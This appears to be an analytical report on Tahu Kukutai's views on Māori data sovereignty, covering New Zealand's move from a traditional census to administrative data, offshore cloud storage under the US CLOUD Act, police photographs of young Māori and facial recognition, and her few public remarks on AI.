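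Kirikowhai Mikaere, the lead data technician at Te Kāhui Raraunga, pointed out in RNZ's *The traditional Census has been switched off* (2025) that people can also be missing from the records entirely. Agencies create most of these records when they provide a service, so someone who avoids doctors and benefit offices may hardly appear. Mikaere still supported modernising the system, as long as the Crown worked with iwi as a real partner.

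Kukutai accepted that other countries manage without a traditional census. The Netherlands does it at a fraction of the cost, but it has high-quality municipal records and a public that understands how the government uses them, and it doesn't collect ethnicity data. New Zealand meets none of those conditions. The day before Reti's announcement, the UK's statistics authority had recommended keeping a traditional census for England and Wales.

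Supporters of the change can fairly say that the census was already failing Māori. Vaithianathan agreed that it had become very expensive, and thought tax records measured income better. She proposed running a shorter, perhaps less frequent census alongside the administrative system for a couple of decades, so that officials could compare the two and fix the weak records before dropping the census. This seems the best way to address both sides' concerns, because without a full count it is hard to know who is missing from the records.

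Kukutai wanted investment in data systems that iwi run themselves. She did not want agencies to collect more iwi data, and said "frankly they have done a poor job". Her approach would leave a gap in the data for some years, since few iwi could replace a national census by 2030.

She also wrote about the subject for an international audience in a *Science* article, "Census in crisis—further erasure of Indigenous Peoples?" She cites it in her Tribunal evidence to support the claim that the decision came at a critical point in the Māori fight for rights and recognition. She also notes there that only 45% of census-taking countries with Indigenous peoples identified them in the 2005 to 2014 census round, so New Zealand was giving up something that most such countries did not have.

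### Nine to Noon and the cost of a census

Kukutai and Polly Atatoa-Carr, a colleague at Te Ngira, discussed the cost on RNZ's Nine to Noon on 3 December 2025. RNZ's *Census concerns over the 'cost of getting it wrong'* (2025) summarises the critics' case that improving administrative data, building the infrastructure and paying for mistakes could cost far more than a traditional census. Stats NZ had gone against the advice of its own expert group and had not asked the group to consider costs.

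Sean Broughton, a general manager at Stats NZ, replied in writing. The agency has $227.12 million for 2024 to 2029 to deliver the next census, and it had projected that a traditional census in 2028 would cost $400 million. On those figures, the new method saves about $173 million, or 43%.

But the two sums may not cover the same work. The $227.12 million runs out in 2029, and the bill doesn't require the first statistics until the year that begins in July 2030. That sum therefore excludes at least a year of preparation and the cost of running the system every year afterwards. Broughton didn't say in the reply what period the $400 million covers. Part of the $227.12 million probably pays for things Stats NZ will need to build only once, though, so later years could be cheaper.

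Other agencies would bear some of the costs the critics have in mind. The New Zealand Government's disclosure statement for the bill says the move to 2030 allows time for "all-of-government efforts" to improve the data. If a health agency has to rebuild a database to record ethnicity properly, it may well have to pay for the work from its own budget. Kukutai had said in June that agencies' systems were outdated and that targeted surveys would be expensive. Mistakes also cost money, such as when a ministry builds a school in the wrong suburb.

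The critics are right only if these extra costs exceed $173 million. That is quite possible across a whole government, but neither RNZ's summary nor Kukutai's June statement includes an estimate. Some of the spending would be worthwhile with or without a census, since hospitals need accurate records.

Broughton made a stronger case about what the records can already do. He said they were the best way to count the population and could supply about half of census variables, including age, birthplace, income, work and education. He also stressed that the new census would be "admin data-first", with surveys still playing an important part.

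That half includes much of what a city council needs, but Broughton's list of high-quality variables leaves out ethnicity, iwi affiliation, language and religion. Kukutai had named the last three among the likely losses, so both of them can be right. They do seem to disagree about children. Broughton said the records were good on the number of children a person has had, while Kukutai expected to lose information on childlessness. This may be because birth records show who has had a child in New Zealand, but can't easily distinguish a woman with no children from one who gave birth overseas.

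### Reusing records without asking

Better records would meet many of the objections about accuracy but make the question of consent more pressing. A woman who gives a clinic her address to get treatment may not know that Stats NZ will use the same record to count her. The agency says it has a "social licence", roughly meaning public acceptance, to link and reuse such information without informed consent. Kukutai responded in June that only about a quarter of people knew the agency well, according to research Stats NZ itself had commissioned. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people can know little about an agency and still not mind what it does.

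In her Tribunal evidence she relied instead on free, prior and informed consent, the right of Indigenous peoples to accept or refuse projects that affect them. She called this right almost impossible to uphold when every contact with an agency produces more data. But the traditional census doesn't rely on consent either, since the law makes people take part. It does give them notice, because they can read the questions, see who is asking, and decide what to write.

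Kukutai's larger objection is that the bill would not give Māori authority over Māori data. The Government Statistician would have to engage with Māori at least every three years and use what they said to inform decisions, but would still make those decisions alone. There is a serious reason for this arrangement: it protects official statistics from politicians and other interested parties. Kukutai's position would be stronger if she explained how shared authority could protect the figures equally well.

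### Māori women on public boards

On the day of the Nine to Noon interview, Kukutai signed her evidence for the Tribunal's inquiry into the Crown's treatment of Māori women. Her clearest example of missing data there concerns public sector boards rather than the census. The Ministry for Women reports each year on who sits on these boards, but the data on its website is divided by gender or by ethnicity, never by both.

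If a ten-member board has five women and three Māori members, it could have anywhere from zero to three Māori women. Kukutai says readers have to calculate the number from the text of the report, which takes time and expertise. Even then, the result covers boards in general and can't show whether Māori women are missing from, say, health or transport boards.

Officials evidently have the information, so they could solve this problem by adding one more table, without improving how they collect data. According to another researcher's report for the same inquiry, people had raised the lack of data on Māori public servants as early as 1998. The example is therefore stronger evidence than a harder technical problem would be for Kukutai's charge that Māori women are not a priority for the Crown.

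Kukutai told the Tribunal that she was not asking the Crown to collect more data on Māori women, or to break down all its data and open it to anyone. She wants Māori to govern the data and decide what to share. That makes sense for health records, but it fits less well with data on board members. They hold public office, and it is hard to see why anyone should need permission to publish how many of them are Māori women.

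### The stalled law

The census bill reached Parliament in March 2026 and passed its first reading with Labour's support. The Justice Committee then received 177 submissions, and many submitters asked for an independent review first. Stats NZ offered a panel of outside experts to assess whether the data was ready, but the panel would not reconsider the decision itself. A majority of the committee still recommended passing the bill.

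Labour and the Greens dissented. Labour wanted an independent review and an independently checked costing. It repeated submitters' fear that the new method could undercount Māori in a way that was harder to detect. The Greens wanted at least one more full census, in 2028, to test the agencies' data. They also cited a submission from Te Mana Raraunga, the network Kukutai helped found, which saw possible benefits in the change but was not ready to give up the in-person census.

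Labour's opposition was enough to stop the change. A yearly census would trigger a yearly review of electoral boundaries unless Parliament also amended the Electoral Act, and that amendment needs the votes of three-quarters of MPs. In August 2026 the new statistics minister, Scott Simpson, left the bill for the next Parliament, interest.co.nz reported in *Census changes put on ice as Labour pulls support*.

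The general election on 7 November has not resolved the matter. Xinhua's *New Zealand election produces hung parliament, neither bloc wins majority* (2026) gives Labour 36 of the 130 seats. The amendment needs three-quarters of the votes, or 98, and the other parties together have 94, so Labour alone can still block it. Christopher Luxon remains caretaker prime minister while the parties negotiate, and Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government unlikely before the new year.

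Existing law still requires a census in 2028. *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026) quotes a report in The Post that Stats NZ had indicated it would be too late to run one in the normal way. A former Government Statistician disagreed, saying it could be done if the agency managed costs "quite brutally" (*Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028 census*, interest.co.nz, 2026). Without more money, Stats NZ would have to run it on $173 million less than it had projected.

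## Cloud storage, surveillance and AI

Kukutai was arguing about where agencies keep their records long before the government proposed to build a census from administrative data. Her fullest interview on the subject is RNZ's *Head in the clouds?* (1 August 2022). She had just co-written a report, *Māori data sovereignty and offshoring Māori data*, for the Data Iwi Leaders Group. Much government data was then stored in Amazon's data centres in Sydney, and she objected that most agencies were rolling out such storage schemes without adequately engaging with Māori.

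### How the data went abroad

Cloud storage is space on another organisation's computers, which the customer reaches over the internet. In 2012 the New Zealand government, worried about losing control of data, restricted agencies' use of office software in the public cloud. By 2016 it had adopted a "cloud-first" policy, which favoured cloud services over machines that agencies ran themselves. The country had no major cloud providers, so the data went overseas. In 2018 the Privacy Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, chose to store the office's own data with Microsoft in Australia. An industry source whom RNZ agreed not to name said many agencies took this as "a green light".

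Kukutai said in Te Ao Māori News' *Maori have no say over data sovereignty* that the government had "always had a cloud-first policy", but the policy was about six years old and had replaced a more cautious one. The correction helps her case, because it means officials once shared some of her worries.

Kukutai told Te Ao Māori News that the US CLOUD Act put Māori data at risk even when it was "stored onshore using a US-based service provider". Under the Act, which Congress passed in 2018, an FBI agent can get a warrant from an American judge and serve it on Amazon in the United States. Amazon must then hand over the data it controls, even if the only copy is in Auckland, unless it successfully contests the warrant in an American court. No New Zealand judge has to approve the warrant, and the person whose data it is may never find out.

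She also named a 2018 Australian law that lets authorities there demand technology companies' help in accessing encrypted data. The law bars orders that would create a "systemic weakness" in a product, so it is not quite a general power to break encryption. RNZ remarked that people who aren't criminals might not have much to worry about from the American law. None of the 2022 coverage gives a case of a foreign agency taking Māori data in this way, and nobody has shown how often the power is used on New Zealanders.

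Kukutai's report applied four principles to storage: control, jurisdiction, accountabilities and guardianship. Suppose a hospital keeps a Māori patient's record on an Amazon server in Sydney. Control concerns whether Māori have any power over where the record goes and who opens it. Jurisdiction concerns which country's courts can demand it. Accountabilities concern whom the hospital and Amazon must answer to if the record leaks. Guardianship concerns whether anyone is looking after it for the patient's descendants as well as the patient. Moving the record to an Amazon server in Auckland would take it out of Australia, but American authorities could still demand it with a warrant. Moving it to a New Zealand company would largely solve the jurisdiction problem but not the other three.

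### What she asked for

Kukutai told RNZ that "Māori need to be involved in system-level decisions" and that the country needed "strategic investment in a wider range of options", including local ones. *Maori Data Experts Challenge Government Moves To Offshore New Zealand Data*, the group's press release on Scoop, lists these decisions as policy on digital public services, the purchasing rules that all agencies share, and the use of cloud services. Kukutai did not ask for a ban on foreign clouds. The report also recommended that agencies write Māori data sovereignty requirements into their cloud contracts, including offshore ones, which implies that offshore contracts would continue.

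The words "system-level" matter because agencies rarely decide separately where data should go. Statistics New Zealand's *Offshoring New Zealand Government Data* (2021), written by consultants, points out that an agency makes that choice whenever it buys any cloud service. A hospital that picks a new booking system, for example, also picks the country where its bookings are stored. Don Christie, who heads the parent company of the local provider Catalyst Cloud, told RNZ that staff often treat the choice as technical and think data sovereignty is above their pay grade. If so, consulting an iwi at the end of each purchase would achieve very little.

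Her statements that week differ on how much power Māori should have. She spoke to RNZ of involvement and to Te Ao Māori News of "a say". But in Waatea News' *Māori dark over data cloud plan* (2022), three days before the RNZ interview, she wanted Māori "to make the decisions about what happens to Māori data". A few seats on a purchasing board would provide involvement or a say, but making the decisions would be close to a veto over most government storage, since nearly every large government dataset includes Māori. The report recommends involvement, so that is the fairest statement of what she asked of the government in 2022.

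It was also softer than a position she had taken two years earlier. On 21 August 2020 Kukutai, Donna Cormack and Chris Cormack published *Whose data is it anyway?* in The Spinoff, an article about how agencies and companies capture people's data without their active consent. They wrote that Māori data sovereignty requires all Māori data to be stored within New Zealand's direct jurisdiction, which, taken literally, rules out storage in Sydney. They added that even storage in New Zealand might not be safe with a foreign owner, because it was unclear who had jurisdiction under the CLOUD Act. By 2022 Kukutai was asking for a choice of providers and better contracts, perhaps because so much of the data had already left the country.

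### The case for the large providers

Agencies that moved to Amazon and Microsoft cited security, cost and convenience. The security argument is serious, because a company with customers worldwide can afford large teams of specialists and spare copies in several places, and a leak from a weak local server would hurt Māori as much as a foreign warrant. Kukutai's report answered that locally owned storage can be very secure, and that the foreign option is "not nearly as overwhelmingly advantageous" as the government made it seem. This leaves open the possibility that the foreign option is somewhat better.

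Kukutai told Te Ao Māori News that a government report overstated the benefits and understated the risks. She may have meant the 2021 report for Stats NZ. The version on data.govt.nz acknowledges that it includes no independent analysis of what onshore and offshore providers can do, so neither side had a neutral comparison to support its claims about relative security.

RNZ's unnamed source said data sovereignty was "almost a lost cause" because everything had moved so quickly to Microsoft and Amazon. This is plausible, since an agency that has trained its staff and built its systems around one company's tools will find it expensive to leave. But government decisions had helped cause the shift. Catalyst Cloud had only just won approval to serve public agencies, after eight years in operation. RNZ noted that Christie had a commercial reason to complain, but the delay is documented.

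Kukutai's reply is weakest on cost. She argued that local investment would pay off over generations, and the press release added that it would build a skilled workforce, but neither gave a cost estimate. A health ministry would want one if it could use a cheaper foreign service and spend the savings on nurses.

In June 2021 the group had signed a mana ōrite (equal standing) agreement with Internal Affairs and the government's chief digital officer, which gave it a way to take part in the discussion. It told RNZ that officials revising the cloud-first policy seemed very eager to address the absence of Te Tiriti from it.

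### Two ways to bring data home

The Office of the Māori Trustee, Te Tumu Paeroa, manages land on behalf of its Māori owners. After years of negotiation, it reached an agreement with Microsoft to move its data from overseas centres to one in New Zealand. Under the agreement, the keys needed to read the encrypted data stay on the Māori side rather than with Microsoft. If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over a file of landowners' names, the FBI would receive a file it couldn't read.

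That deals with much of the CLOUD Act problem and suggests that the contract terms Kukutai's report recommended are attainable. But Microsoft still runs the data centre, maintains the software and sets the price. A customer may also have to unlock data before a cloud program can search or edit it, so how much protection the keys give depends on what the office does with its files. The office was also negotiating over records it already controlled, whereas a hapū whose health data in practice belongs to a ministry has no contract to negotiate.

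Te Pā Tūwatawata, the storage network that Te Kāhui Raraunga announced in May 2026, does not rely on a foreign company. Māori scientists and engineers led the work, using open-source technology. An iwi that wants to store recordings of its elders first discusses its needs. The network encrypts the recordings in transit and in storage, and only the iwi has the keys. Erena Mikaere, the project's principal advisor, told RNZ that iwi could give their most sensitive knowledge extra protection, and that some had already asked about using the network for their archives.

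The network is decentralised, with no reliance on one central store. Some Māori groups were already doing something similar on a very small scale in 2022. Ben Tairea, a co-founder of the whakapapa website Āhau, told RNZ that some iwi, marae and land trusts kept their own servers in people's houses. He had one in a closet in his lounge. A professional service should be much less vulnerable than these home servers to fire, theft and forgotten updates.

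Te Pā Tūwatawata is limited mostly because an iwi can store only the data it has, and Mikaere acknowledged that others hold many of the old audio and video recordings. If a broadcaster gives an iwi a copy of a tape and keeps the original, the iwi controls only one of the two copies. The same problem arose with the moa genome. Agencies still decide where to keep the hospital, tax and school records that worried Kukutai in 2022. Te Pā Tūwatawata is also a commercial service, so a small hapū will have to find the money to use it. It provides part of what Kukutai and colleagues called for in 2023, a data system outside the public sector, but it doesn't give Māori the role in government decisions that she asked for in the RNZ interview.

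Local storage also offers no protection from New Zealand's own authorities. Police with a search warrant can require people to unlock data, whoever owns the server. This is a large gap for Kukutai, because much of what she has said and written about surveillance concerns the New Zealand state.

### Police photographs and facial recognition

In the Spinoff article, Kukutai and the Cormacks traced surveillance of Māori back to the native schools, child welfare and the forerunner of the statistics department, which they said had all served the state's aim of assimilation. One of their modern examples was the testing of community wastewater by ESR, a government research institute, which measures the use of methamphetamine and other drugs for the police. The tests comply with privacy law and don't identify anyone, but they can still single out a town. They wanted residents to be at the centre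 of decisions about the testing, and acknowledged that the same technique can detect Covid-19.

*Indigenous Peoples, Data, and the Coloniality of Surveillance* (Cormack and Kukutai, 2022) describes surveillance as an enduring characteristic of colonialism for Indigenous peoples. A recent test of that claim in New Zealand began when whānau in Wairarapa complained that police were photographing their young people without good reason. The privacy and police watchdogs reported in *IPCA/OPC joint inquiry into Police conduct when photographing members of the public* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner, 2022) that officers had routinely taken and kept photographs unlawfully. Thousands of the pictures were on individual officers' phones.

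The inquiry found that police were generally unaware of the Privacy Act. That probably explains much of the law-breaking, but not whom the officers chose to photograph. About half of the pictures were of Māori, according to RNZ's *Māori advocates outraged police photos could be legalised* (2022), although Māori make up less than a fifth of the population. The police association replied that Māori were over-represented among people found in "suspicious circumstances". But officers decide which circumstances are suspicious, so this reply assumes that their judgement was sound, which the whānau disputed. Chris Hipkins, then the police minister, thought the balance had shifted too far towards privacy and suggested changing the law so that officers could keep taking such photographs.

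Pennington reported in *Police Miss Deadline To Delete Unlawfully Gathered Photos Of Young Māori* that the photos were hard to delete because many were unlabelled and scattered across different systems, so police needed a new plan to deal with them. Organisations can't return, restrict or destroy records they can't find, which is a practical reason to do the classification work on which the Māori Data Governance Model depends.

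When the photographs first became news, Te Mana Raraunga (2021) asked the police whether they were using them for facial recognition. Donna Cormack spoke for the network. Kukutai addressed the subject in April 2025 in "Protecting pieces of us", a commentary in *Science*. Facial recognition software turns a face into a set of measurements and looks for a close match on a list. A looser standard for a match identifies more of the people on the list but also wrongly flags more people who aren't on it. Biometric Update's *Maori expert criticizes New Zealand’s biometric code* summarises her examples, which include the police photographs and a Māori woman whom supermarket staff confronted in 2024 after wrongly identifying her as a shoplifter.

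Kukutai objected partly to inaccuracy and bias, which better software might reduce. She also argued that biometric information is tied to whakapapa and so has "a collective as well as a personal dimension". This argument is stronger for DNA than for faces. Relatives' DNA led police to the Golden State Killer, but photographs of his cousins probably would not have. For faces, the stronger collective argument is about profiling, because a system that often misidentifies Māori shoppers affects all of them, related or not.

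New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner was then considering public feedback on a draft biometrics code. The draft included an assessment of cultural effects on Māori among its safeguards, but Kukutai wrote that it fell short of what Māori expected and of what the commissioner's office had indicated. She was more hopeful about the Privacy Act, the law behind the code. In Scoop's *Māori Concerns About Misuse Of Facial Recognition Technology Highlighted In Science*, she called the Act unique internationally because it requires the commissioner to take account of cultural perspectives on privacy. She wanted regulators to protect biometric data "to the strongest extent possible", partly because changing geopolitics had made such data more dangerous in the wrong hands.

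On this subject she was relying on a state regulator, although she had told Mathias three years earlier that real transformation lay outside the government's machinery. These positions are compatible, because an iwi can build its own archive but can't bind a supermarket without the law. She was due to join the first Indigenous privacy panel at the Global Privacy Summit in Washington that month. Waatea News' *Professor Tahu Kukutai* (2025) lists a 1 May radio interview about the commentary, but the listing repeats the press release and does not quote her.

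### What she has said about AI

Kukutai has said little in public about AI beyond facial recognition. The programme for the Tikanga in Technology gathering, TINT 2025 (2025), lists her in a session on Māori data privacy on 11 February 2025 and on the closing panel, "Future research directions", the next day. Other people led the sessions on algorithms and on language models for te reo Māori. The programme lists only scheduled speakers and topics, so it is not evidence of her views on AI.

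When Te Pā Tūwatawata launched, Mikaere argued that there can be no AI governance without data governance, and that large models already give answers about the Māori world that aren't necessarily true. Kukutai advises the group behind the network and may well agree, but the coverage of the launch does not quote her. Her reported remarks from 2026 are mostly about population.

There is also no sign that she went to the workshop on Indigenous data sovereignty and AI held in Texcoco, Mexico, from 25 to 27 February 2026. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA) organised it and lists members of Te Mana Raraunga and Te Kāhui Raraunga among the participants. Whakauae's *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering* (2026) reports about 60 participants but names only Whakauae's own researcher, Logan Hamley. Participants began drafting recommendations on AI for GIDA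 to publish, but a joint text would not show Kukutai's own views.

Kukutai has no public statement on record about the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. When she talks about control, she means Māori control of data, and she wants to hold agencies and companies to account. She may say more in February 2027, when many of those who met in Texcoco plan to continue the work in Aotearoa.
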